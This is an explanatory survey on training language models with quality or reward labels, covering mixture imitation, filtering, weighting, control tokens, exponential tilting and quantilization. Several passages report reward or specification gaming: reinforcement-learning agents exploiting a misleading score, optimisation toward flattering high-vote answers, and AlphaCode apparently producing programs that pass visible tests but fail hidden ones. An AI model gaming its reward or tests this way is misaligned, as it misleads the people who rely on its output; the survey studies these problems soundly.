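# Conditioning on quality or reward labels to imitate the best writers in a mixed corpus

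## What does it mean to imitate only the best writers in a mixed corpus?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers train it on a large corpus of text, mostly written by people, and then generate new text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. The corpus is nearly always mixed, meaning that its writers vary in quality, and the good ones may be rare. A model that predicts the corpus well can write like any of them, including the bad ones. One remedy is to condition on quality labels. The developer keeps all the text, labels each piece by quality, trains the model on the text and labels together, and supplies the high label when asking the model to write.

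Suppose someone asks on a programming forum how to store passwords. A security engineer recommends a slow, salted hash function, and a student posts working code that saves the passwords as plain text. Both answers are fluent, and both can end up in a model's training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which documents a family of code models, lists 11.4 million Stack Overflow questions, with their multiple answers, among the training text. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) grouped near-duplicate security code from Stack Overflow answers and counted 1,802 secure snippets and 1,319 insecure ones. One contributor surveyed in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) blamed the poor quality on the number of hobbyists who answer.

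### Training as imitation of a mixture

Suppose the corpus has several kinds of writer. Let $w_k$ be the share of the text that kind $k$ wrote, and $p_k(x)$ the probability that a writer of that kind produces the text $x$. The corpus as a whole then follows the distribution

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

In next-token training, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the total loss over the corpus is lowest when the model's distribution equals the data distribution $p(x)$. The loss has no term for quality, so a beginner's sentence counts as much as an expert's sentence of the same length.

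Researchers in robotics and control call this kind of training behavioural cloning. It fits a model to reproduce recorded choices, which for text means each next token a writer chose. The literature calls the person or program that made the choices "the expert", which is misleading here. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the method with the logarithmic loss used to train language models, and they stress that their expert can be any source of behaviour, even a poor one.

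Suppose experts write 30% of a forum's answers and give secure code 90% of the time, while beginners write the other 70% and give secure code 40% of the time. A perfect imitator of the forum gives secure code with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55$. More data and a bigger model bring an imitator closer to 0.55, not to the experts' 0.9. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for writers who contribute equally and all answer the same questions. The ideal imitator's distribution is the average of the writers' distributions, so its average reward cannot exceed the best writer's. The proof assumes sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities. Sharpening them towards the most likely answer works like a majority vote and can exceed that limit, but *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that the writers' errors must be uncorrelated.

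The 0.55 describes the forum before the model has been given any particular context. Once there is some text to continue, that text is evidence about who is writing, and a good predictor has to use it. Andreas (2022) examined this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each article had a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles, then sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A linear classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first type, 89% of its output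 matched that type.

This is a very clean setting, and Andreas grants that real models infer their authors less neatly. Still, it is the main reason to expect that a remedy exists. A network that has fitted the whole mixture can distinguish between its writers, so something in the context might lead it to imitate the right one. The context can also lead it to imitate the wrong one. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model prompted with low-quality code is likely to continue with more low-quality code, even when the user wants something better.

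### Falsehoods, abuse and bugs

If the mixture account is right, some of a model's faults come from doing its training task well. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for answers that repeat human errors, and argued that scale alone would not remove them. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, which repeated a popular misconception when asked what percentage of the brain people typically use. The paper attributes this answer to GPT-3 being good at its objective. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Gehman and colleagues, who found that models produced abusive language with non-negligible probability even after innocuous prompts, and that larger models were not necessarily less abusive.

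Buggy code gives the most literal example of copying. For *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code that came before each faulty line. They then compared the line each model wrote next with both the faulty original and the later repair. On average, a model produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4 was right 12.27% of the time on these lines, compared with 29.85% on ordinary code. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44.44% matched the historical bug exactly. The even split can't be generalized to all code, because the study tested only places where a human programmer had already made a mistake. The comparison also relies on how similar the lines look, since a single line cannot run. These limitations don't explain the exact matches as easily. Either the models remembered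 the faulty file or the faulty line is the most likely continuation, and faithful imitation would reproduce the bug in both cases.

### What one can do with a quality score

All the remedies discussed here need a scorer, which is anything that rates the quality of text. It can be forum votes, a classifier that estimates how abusive a sentence is, a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), or a suite of tests that code must pass. Korbak and colleagues, for example, used a toxicity classifier for prose and an automatic style checker for Python. We write $R(x)$ for the score of a text $x$. A developer can use the score to decide whether to delete a text, how much it should count, or how to label it.

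Filtering removes text that falls below some threshold, and the model trains on the rest. For example, *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, describes a rule that drops Reddit comments with fewer than 3 votes. Filters can be coarser than this. The filter in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* scored how well each answer matched its question, averaged the scores for each question, and then kept or removed the question with all its answers. A bad answer therefore stays in if the other answers raise the average enough, so the filtered data still mixes the forum's experts and beginners.

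Weighting keeps every text but changes how much each one counts in the loss. In reward-weighted regression, one of the methods that Korbak and colleagues compare, the developer multiplies each segment's loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the segment's score and $\beta$ sets how steeply the weight falls as the score drops. With $\beta = 0.5$, a segment that scores one point below another counts for $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, as much. A very large $\beta$ makes the weights nearly equal, as in ordinary training, while a very small one puts almost all the weight on the top-scoring text, which is close to filtering.

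Labelling changes neither the text nor its weight in training. The developer turns the score into a quality label, often a coarse one such as "good" or "bad", and inserts it before the text as a special token called a control token. The model then trains on the labelled sequence in the usual way, and at generation time it continues from the "good" token. This procedure is called conditional training. Korbak and colleagues labelled each sentence or line of code separately, so a single document could switch between good and bad many times. Labels can also record information other than a score. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels text with its web source, and prompting the model with en.wikipedia.org made its output less toxic.

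The main difference between filtering and labelling is that filtering keeps poor text out of training, while labelling teaches the model to predict all of it and to associate it with a particular token. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) argues that this knowledge can be useful for content moderation, where a model has to recognise abuse without producing any. However, the model also keeps the ability to write badly, and the label for poor text can prompt it to do so.

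### The same problem in games and robots

Most of the theory behind quality labels comes from offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner normally finds one by trial and error. In the offline version, it can't run trials and has to make the best policy it can from a fixed set of records of someone else's behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where the records are treatment histories and an untested policy could harm patients.

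In text, the situation is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the language model, and the records are the corpus. The return is the total reward over a whole sequence of actions, so for a forum answer it might be the votes the finished answer received. Return conditioning, a close relative of conditional training, trains a policy to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. The trained policy then receives a high return as input.

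A raw return can mislead, because some situations are easier than others. An answer with 9 votes on an obscure question where the average is 2 is probably better work than an answer with 40 votes on a much-visited question where the average is 60. Advantage corrects for this by measuring how much better an action is than the average action that the same writers, or players, took in the same situation. The two answers have advantages of +7 and −20. Formally, the advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return averaged over the actions those writers would take there. Weighting schemes and labels can both use advantage in place of the raw return.

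Then there is coverage, or how often the training data contain the outcome that one later asks for. Levine and colleagues note that if the records contain no examples of high reward, it may be impossible to discover how to get any. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, measure the shortfall with a number $C^*$. It equals 1 when the records come from an optimal player, and if some move turns up in the records only a third as often as in optimal play, $C^*$ is at least 3. Their bound on how far a behavioural clone falls short of optimal play is, up to constant factors,

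$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|\,H\,\iota}{N},$$

where $H$ is the effective length of the task, $|S|$ the number of possible situations, $N$ the number of recorded steps and $\iota$ a logarithmic factor. As the records grow, the second term goes to zero and the first does not move. That is the forum clone stuck at 0.55 again, here for decision problems with a finite list of situations. Their bound for an algorithm that also learns from the rewards does go to zero, given finite $C^*$.

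Filtering can still beat more elaborate algorithms. In *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) picked out the expert-looking records from robot data of mixed quality, cloned only those, and outperformed several offline reinforcement learning methods. Coverage matters for text too. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define coverage as the probability that a model places on high-quality responses. They doubt that next-token prediction can provide it unless the corpus already contains such responses at a reasonable rate.

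### Best writer, best texts, highest score

"Imitate the best" can mean several things, and the forum example shows how they differ. In this example, experts wrote 300 of the 1,000 answers, and 270 of those are secure. Beginners wrote the other 700, of which 280 are secure.

A model that imitates the best writers writes as the experts do. Its answers are secure 90% of the time and share the experts' other habits, such as leaving out steps that seem obvious to them. A model can instead imitate the best texts, which here are the 550 secure answers, whoever wrote them. Its answers are then always secure if the scorer is right and the imitation is perfect, but beginners wrote slightly more than half of those 550, so the model will also learn any of their other mistakes that the scorer did not check for. Rules for selecting real data mix the two approaches. *YuLan* (2024), which documents a Chinese-English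 model, describes keeping the five highest-scoring Stack Exchange answers to each question, which selects by text, and also keeping well-upvoted answers only from users with a strong record, which takes the writer into account.

Maximising the score is a different aim, because it doesn't require the output to resemble the corpus. If the score is forum votes, the ideal output is whatever would get the most votes, perhaps a joke or a confident answer that flatters the person asking, and perhaps something no one on the forum has ever written. Reinforcement learning against a reward model moves towards such outputs unless something constrains it. Conditional training only teaches a model what text with a high label tends to look like, so ideally the model imitates the texts the scorer rates best. Those ratings may be poor, and *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*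 cites earlier studies that found insecure code in highly upvoted and even accepted answers.

Conditioning on labels raises the questions of what a model learns from a label, where the labels should come from, and whether a high label reflects skill or luck. Other questions are when it is better to label poor text than to delete it, and why some models ignore the label they are given. There is also the question of whether a model trained only on this corpus can write something better than the best text in it, perhaps once its own output is scored and fed back.

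## What does a model learn from text that carries a quality label?

An ideal model matches the distribution of its training text. After the "good" token, it therefore matches the distribution of the texts that followed this token in training, which we write as $p(x \mid \text{good})$. The chance that a random text from the corpus is $x$ and also has the good label equals $p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good})$, and it equals $p(x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x)$ as well. Setting the two equal and dividing gives Bayes' rule:

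$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}.$$

The first factor, $p(x)$, is how often the corpus's writers produce the text $x$. The second, $p(\text{good} \mid x)$, is the chance that the scorer labels $x$ good. This chance is 0 or 1 for a fixed test, and somewhere between when the label comes from voters who disagree. The denominator is the share of all texts labeled good, and makes the probabilities sum to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) interprets conditional training on text in the same way, with the corpus as the prior and the scorer as the evidence.

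The formula describes what the network would learn with unlimited data, though the network trains only on labelled text and never calculates the right-hand side. A label can make a text more or less likely, but if no writer in the corpus would ever produce that text, then $p(x) = 0$ and its probability stays at zero with the label. An ideal filter that kept only the good texts would give the same target distribution, so the choice between labelling and filtering has to be made on other grounds.

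### Three writers

Suppose a corpus comes from three writers, A, B and C. A is the best but writes little, while C writes most of the text and is rarely good.

| Writer | Share of corpus | Share of own texts that are good | Share of all good texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 31% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 23% |

The good texts make up $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ of the corpus, and A, the best writer, wrote $0.08 / 0.26$, or 31%, of them. A model that continues from the "good" token imitates B more often than A because, although B succeeds half as often, B writes three times as much.

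If the label is exact, the model's output is still always good, whereas only 80% of A's texts are. The model doesn't have to go beyond its data to do this, because it only drops the fifth of A's texts that are bad and adds the good ones by B and C. Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator can't beat the best writer on average, but their proof applies to a model that has no labels to learn from.

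A language model writes one token at a time, so it helps to see the same rule at a single step. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive it for actions and returns. If $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the policy that produced the records, then a policy that has learned perfectly from them and receives the target return $g$ follows

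$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Conditioning on a return $g$ makes an action $a$ more likely if $g$ follows $a$ in situation $s$ more often than it follows $s$ in general. A high return can also come from chance, and the formula doesn't correct for that. The formula comes from a paper on control problems, but it applies to text if $a$ is the next token, $s$ is the text so far and $g$ is the label.

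Suppose each of the three writers always begins with their own stock phrase. Conditioning on the good label multiplies the probability of A's phrase by $0.8/0.26$, raising it from 10% to 31%, and lowers the probability of C's phrase from 60% to 23%. Once C's phrase has appeared, whether the model generated it or a user typed it, the label can no longer make the model write like A. The model then continues the way C does in the one out of ten of C's texts that is good.

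### When the scorer makes mistakes

Real scorers are rarely exact. Suppose ours flags 90% of the good texts and 10% of the bad ones. Out of every 1,000 texts, 260 are good and 740 are bad, so it flags 234 good texts and 74 bad ones. Only 76% of the flagged texts are good. A model that imitates them perfectly is therefore worse than one that imitates A without a scorer, because 80% of A's texts are good.

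Many bad texts are flagged as good because the corpus contains so many of them. Writer C contributes 35% of the flagged texts, and half of those are bad. If a scorer flagged every good text and 10% of the bad ones, only 78% of the flagged texts would be good. If it flagged half of the good texts and 2% of the bad ones, 90% of the flagged texts would be good. To match writer A's share of good texts while flagging 90% of the good texts, the scorer would have to flag less than about 8% of the bad ones.

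So a scorer's accuracy on a balanced test set is also a poor guide to how reliable its labels will be on a corpus. If C wrote ten times as much as before, the share of good texts would fall from 26% to 12.5%, and only 56% of the texts the same scorer flagged as good would be good.

### Labelling the writer or the text

Bayes' rule applies to any label, including the writer's name. If the developer labels each text with its author and then asks for A, the model samples from the $p(x \mid \text{A})$ it learned, which covers all of A's texts, including the bad ones.

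As with the forum's experts, a model that imitates A also picks up A's other habits. A model that imitates texts labeled good picks up those habits only in part. Suppose A warns readers about exceptions in 90% of texts, B in 50% and C in 10%, that these rates are the same in each writer's good and bad texts, and that the scorer ignores such warnings. A model that imitates A gives a warning 90% of the time. A model that imitates the good texts does so only 53% of the time, because it learns from all three writers in proportion to the number of good texts each wrote. That is still above the 30% rate in the whole corpus, because the writers who score well also tend to give warnings.

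Author labels suit qualities that the best writers have but nobody can measure, such as judgement about what to leave out, while text labels suit qualities that a test can check and that even the best writers sometimes lack. Author labels are also less sensitive to the make-up of the corpus. If C wrote ten times as much, C would supply 75% of the good texts and A only 10%. Even with an exact scorer, a model conditioned on the "good" label would then write more like C, but a model conditioned on A's label would write as it did before.

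A developer who has both kinds of information can label each text with both its author and the flawed scorer's flag. When the model then writes under the labels "A" and "flagged", 97% of its output is good, because few of A's texts are bad and the scorer has few chances to flag a bad one by mistake. However, texts with both labels make up only 7.4% of the corpus, so the model has less to learn from.

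### How far a label moves the model

The usual measure of how far a distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One takes the ratio of the new probability of each text to its old probability, and averages the logarithm of this ratio over texts from the new distribution. An exact label makes every good text $1/p(\text{good})$ times as likely as it was. The ratio is the same for every text that the conditioned model can write, so the average is simply

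$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln \frac{1}{p(\text{good})} = \ln \frac{1}{0.26} \approx 1.35 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm. In practical terms, someone who drew texts from the unlabelled model and threw away the bad ones would need about 3.8 draws for each good text. A label that only the top 1% of texts carry corresponds to 4.6 nats and 100 draws.

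How far the "good" token shifts the model on a particular question depends on the share of answers to that question that are good. The shift is 0.1 nats when 90% of the answers are good and 4.6 nats when 1% are, so the token changes the model's output far more on hard questions than on easy ones.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, of all the distributions that produce only acceptable text, the original model conditioned on acceptability has the lowest KL divergence from the original model. Conditioning also preserves the relative odds of acceptable texts, so if one was three times as likely as another before conditioning, it still is afterwards. A model that wrote only A's good texts would also produce only good text, but its KL divergence from the corpus would be $\ln(1/0.08)$, or 2.53 nats, assuming that one can always tell from a text who wrote it.

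The KL divergence measures how selective a label is, but a selective label can be useless. If we label texts that have an even number of letters, conditioning on that label moves a model by about 0.69 nats without improving its writing. The formula $\ln(1/p)$ also assumes that the text alone determines the label. Our flawed scorer flags 30.8% of the corpus, which corresponds to 1.18 nats if it always gives the same text the same label. If its errors were random, so that a second reading might reverse them, the divergence would be only 0.54 nats.

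### Threshold labels and exponential tilting

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty on the same KL divergence. The developer starts from a trained model $p$ and looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p),$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for the text $x$ and $\beta$ is the price of each nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best $\pi$ is

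$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z$ making the probabilities add up to one. This is the exponential tilt of $p$. Without the penalty, they point out, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and this would happen even if the reward were perfect.

To prove this, we solve the last equation for $r(x)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ and is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this argument, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) adds that any other model falls short of the best value by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

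The factor $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ plays the role of $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ in Bayes' rule. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as the log-likelihood in a Bayesian update and notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest. Conditioning on a label is the special case $r(x) = \beta \ln p(\text{good} \mid x)$. If the label is exact, the reward is zero for good text and minus infinity for bad text.

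An ordinary reward of 1 for good text and 0 for bad has a weaker effect, because it multiplies the odds of good text by $e^{1/\beta}$. For the three writers, this gives 49% good texts at $\beta = 1$, 72% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 95% at $\beta = 0.25$. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), which trained models to meet conditions such as containing a certain word, draws the same contrast, since penalised reward trades the condition against closeness to the original model rather than enforcing it. Our flawed scorer multiplies the odds of good text by 9, which gives 76% good texts, the same as this reward at $\beta \approx 0.46$.

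The equivalence applies to the optimum. Korbak distinguishes it from the stronger hypothesis that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback in practice are best understood as conditional models.

The methods differ more when there are more than two grades. Suppose 6% of the corpus is excellent (score 2), 20% is adequate (score 1) and 74% is bad (score 0), so that the good label still covers 26%. Setting $\beta \approx 0.47$ then puts the tilt at the same distance from the corpus as the label.

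| | Corpus | Good label | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad texts | 74% | 0% | 11% |
| Adequate texts | 20% | 77% | 25% |
| Excellent texts | 6% | 23% | 64% |
| Mean score | 0.32 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| KL from corpus | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Largest rise in any text's probability | none | 3.8 times | 10.6 times |

At the same KL divergence from the original model, the exponential tilt has a higher mean score than conditioning on the label, and no model could do better. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that the models with the highest expected reward at each KL divergence form an exponential family, which includes this tilt. The tilt favours excellent texts heavily enough to offset the bad ones it still produces. Conditioning on the label excludes bad texts and favours all texts above the threshold equally. The better choice depends on whether a bad text does more harm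 than an excellent one does good.

A developer can make the label finer, and asking for "excellent" would move the model by 2.81 nats. But labels that name an exact score behave differently from thresholds. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, which covers simulated control tasks, Zhou and Levine (2026) observe that conditioning a policy on one exact advantage makes better actions less likely, as well as worse ones, because they don't match the request. In our example, a model given the label "adequate" would never write anything excellent.

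### Quantilization

Conditioning on the threshold label is also closely related to quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed for agents whose stated goal leaves out something their designers care about. As described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer draws at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility, instead of taking the best available action. The base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. If the actions are texts, the base distribution is the corpus, and the top fraction is $q = 0.26$, then the quantilizer in our example samples from exactly $p(x \mid \text{good})$.

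Taylor's guarantee therefore carries over to an ideal model under an exact threshold label. No text becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid \text{good})}[c(x)] \le \frac{1}{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[c(x)].$$

Sampling from the top 10% causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as sampling from the base, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even for harm the scorer can't detect. For example, if one text in 1,000 contains malicious code, the model under the good label writes such code at most once in 260 texts, even if the scorer rates every malicious text as good. Under the tilt in the table, the limit is about once in 94.

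According to MIRI's announcement, quantilization is optimal among strategies with this bound on harm, just as the tilt is optimal for a given KL divergence. Quantilization limits how much more likely any single text can become, while a KL limit constrains only an average over texts. The limit on single texts is more useful to a designer worried about rare disasters that the scorer can't detect.

However, the bound is weak when a flaw is common in the corpus. If 30% of the texts have a flaw that the scorer misses, the upper bound on the share of output with that flaw is more than 100%, so it provides no protection. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and labels on single sentences raise a similar problem. If each sentence has a 26% chance of being good, regardless of what came before it, then asking for five good sentences in a row can make a particular passage about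 840 times ($3.85^5$) as likely as it would be without the request.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, giving the agents a misleading score in each. In the hopping task, for instance, they got credit for leaning forward, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. Carey ranked recordings of human play by the misleading score and trained quantilizers to imitate only the top fraction. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on the misleading score did well on it but badly on the real objective, where the quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the recordings, imitating the top 1% was clearly better in the hopping task, but in the other two tasks, imitating all of them worked somewhat better than imitating those with the highest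 scores.

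## Where do quality labels come from, and how are they attached?

The three-writer example assumed that every text already had a label. In practice, a developer has to find or make a label for each text in a very large corpus, then feed that label to the network in some form. The earliest systems mostly used information that came with the text, such as star ratings and web addresses, and labels from learned scorers came later.

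### From film reviews to learned scores

In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) wanted to control style more than quality. They collected about a million film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, split them into 2.8 million sentences and gave each sentence six labels. Some labels came from the site's records. A sentence was "professional" if its writer was a critic or a "super-reviewer", a title the site gives to writers of high-quality reviews, and positive if the review gave the film four or five stars. Other labels came from crude rules about the words. For instance, a sentence was "personal" if it contained "I" or "my", and "descriptive" if at least 35% of its tokens were adjectives.

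At each step, Ficler and Goldberg's network received the previous word and a list of numbers encoding all six labels. They tested whether the labels helped by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 24.4 without labels and 23.3 with them. Swapping a label for its opposite raised it to 25 for "professional", 27.5 for "personal", and only 24.3 for "positive". Ficler and Goldberg copied each review's star rating to all its sentences, even a complaint in the middle of a glowing review, and they acknowledge this as a flaw.

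They also trained a separate model on only the sentences that had the desired labels. This worked better when they asked for only a few labels and many sentences matched. As they added labels, fewer sentences matched, and the single model conditioned on labels did better because it could learn from sentences that shared only some of them.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, put the labels into the text itself. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and began every training sequence with a control code, a token that named the text's source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular section of Reddit. After this first code, reviews also carried their star rating, and many web pages carried their full address. Given the code for reviews, the model praised a hair product when the rating was 5.0 and complained about a flimsy phone case when it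 was 1.0.

In both of these studies, the stars rate the film or the product, not the review. A one-star review can be very well written, and a model asked for five stars will produce praise, which isn't the same as good prose. Controlling writing quality requires labels based on how well the text itself is written.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) did this for solutions to programming contest problems. DeepMind, an AI company, trained AlphaCode on solutions tagged as correct or incorrect, and always gave it the "correct" tag when it wrote new ones. A year later, Korbak and colleagues labelled ordinary training text with automatic scorers. Besides the toxicity classifier and the style checker, they used a detector of personal information such as email addresses. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, Rallio (2023) described a project at LAION, a group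 that releases open datasets and models, in which a language model wrote descriptive tags and a short synopsis to go before each training text. Rallio adds that Google used conditional training for PaLM 2, citing the control tokens in that model's technical report.

More recent work often uses labels to make training more efficient, and treats control as a bonus. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* calls its method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) asked whether quality scores and topics could make training more efficient, as web addresses do. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) documents a much larger model, with 196 billion parameters, that also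 saw a line of metadata before each training text. This metadata gives the type of content, its language, its domain and its source, but not its quality.

### The same answer under each scheme

Suppose a forum answer about storing passwords reads: "Use a slow, salted hash. Only an idiot stores plain text." The advice is sound, but the second sentence is rude. The table uses made-up values to show roughly how each scheme would label the answer.

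| Scheme | Label | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ficler and Goldberg | Professional, not personal, short, and so on | Alongside every word, as a list of numbers |
| Keskar and colleagues | A code for web pages, then the page's address | The code starts every training sequence, and the address starts the document |
| *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* | "Correct solution", if the answer were a program that worked | Ahead of the program |
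| Korbak and colleagues | "Good" for the first sentence, "bad" for the second | Before each sentence |
| *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* | "URL: stackoverflow.com" | Before the text, followed by a blank line |
| Fan and colleagues | "34", for an educational score of 3.4 | Between two marker tokens, before or after the text |
| StepFun | Web, English, programming, name of the site | Before the text, as a readable string |

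Only the labels in the AlphaCode, Korbak and Fan rows grade the text, and each grades something different. A toxicity classifier penalizes the word "idiot" whether or not the hash function works, while a test suite checks only the function.

### What each kind of label measures

Source labels take no extra work to collect and are almost never wrong, since a page's address is recorded with it. But the source is only loosely related to quality. Keskar and colleagues showed this with a model that gives the probability of a text under each source label. They used Bayes' rule to rank the sources by how well each fit a given text. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top three were Reddit's sections for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. They explain that contradictory claims often appear in the same places, and they warn against treating the ranking as a measure of truth.

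Source labels can improve training even when they mean nothing to a reader. In one MeCo experiment, each web address was replaced with a random string, and the model averaged 56.7 over ten tests, the same as with real addresses and higher than the 55.7 from ordinary training. The benefit therefore seems to come from labels showing which documents belong together. Random strings are less useful for controlling the model's output, though, because nobody can guess what a new one would mean.

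Votes and stars depend on how many readers a post had as well as on what they liked, and older posts have had longer to collect them. GitHub users star whole repositories, so if labels were based on stars, a careless script in a famous project would get the same label as the project's best code. Voters also miss faults such as insecure code.

Tests come closest to the exact labels of the three-writer example, at least for what they check. AlphaCode used such a label, and giving it the "incorrect" tag lowered its score when it was allowed only ten submissions per problem, but not when a problem counted as solved if any of its many attempts was right. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* suggests that the system then wrote more programs that passed the example tests in the problem statement but failed the hidden ones. If so, it could still find a right answer somewhere among its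 attempts, but more of them only looked right.

Classifier scores can cover any text but may be several steps removed from a human judgement. The scores that Fan and colleagues used come with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A large language model graded 410,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much simpler model, a linear regressor, then learned to predict these grades and scored the rest. A label of 4 is therefore a prediction of the grade the language model would give a page for educational value, and an excellent short story could easily get a low score. Toxicity classifiers are narrower still, since they only detect a fault, and they may find nothing wrong with the student's plain-text password code from the forum example.

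Reward models predict human preferences. They suit essays or advice, for which no test of quality exists, but their scores combine everything that sways a rater, including tone and length. Korbak and colleagues use the term "reward model" loosely, since none of their three scorers predicts which of two texts people would prefer overall.

Any learned scorer has to process the whole corpus, which can take a lot of compute. The MeCo researchers also had an 8-billion-parameter model write a two- or three-word topic for each document. This took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model, and the average score was 56.6, no better than with web addresses, which take no compute to produce.

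### Choosing the unit, the grades and the threshold

A developer can label a whole document or each part of it. Whole-document labels suit scorers that need the full context, such as a test suite, which can only run a complete program. But they give good and bad parts the same label when quality varies within a document, as in the password answer. Labelling each sentence or line can separate those parts, and Korbak and colleagues found that it worked substantially better. It also suited their toxicity classifier, which was trained on short online comments. It suited code style less well, because whether a line breaks a style rule can depend on the lines before it.

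Using only two labels is simple and gives the model plenty of examples of each. More labels let the developer ask for something rarer, but leave fewer examples of each. The developer can divide the scores into equal intervals or into quantile bins, which each hold the same share of the corpus. Most text has a toxicity score close to zero, for example, so equal intervals would put nearly all of it in one bin. With ten quantile bins, the top label marks the tenth of the corpus that the scorer rates best, which may still be poor if the corpus is poor.

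A developer can also write the score as a number. Fan and colleagues compared two versions of the educational score, one rounded to a whole number and one multiplied by ten and truncated, so that 3.47 became 34. Only the finer version sped up training when placed before the text. Their corpus contained only pages that scored 3 or higher, so the rounded version had just three grades, none of which stood for poor writing.

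With two labels, which text counts as good depends on the threshold. Korbak and colleagues set a strict one for toxicity, labeling a sentence good only if the classifier gave it a probability of being toxic of at most 0.00056, or about 1 in 1,800. A sentence with a 1% chance of being toxic therefore got the "bad" label, even though it is almost certainly harmless if the classifier's probabilities are roughly right. For personal information and code style, a single detected problem made a sentence or line bad.

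A strict threshold keeps most faults out of the text labeled "good", but it also labels a lot of acceptable text "bad". This may matter little for a fault like toxicity, because plenty of clean text remains. If the label marks something good but rare, such as a correct proof, a strict threshold could leave too few good examples to learn from.

### Before or after the text

A label placed before the text $x$ influences every prediction that follows. If $c$ is the label, the training loss for the pair is

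$$-\log p(c, x) = -\log p(c) - \log p(x \mid c).$$

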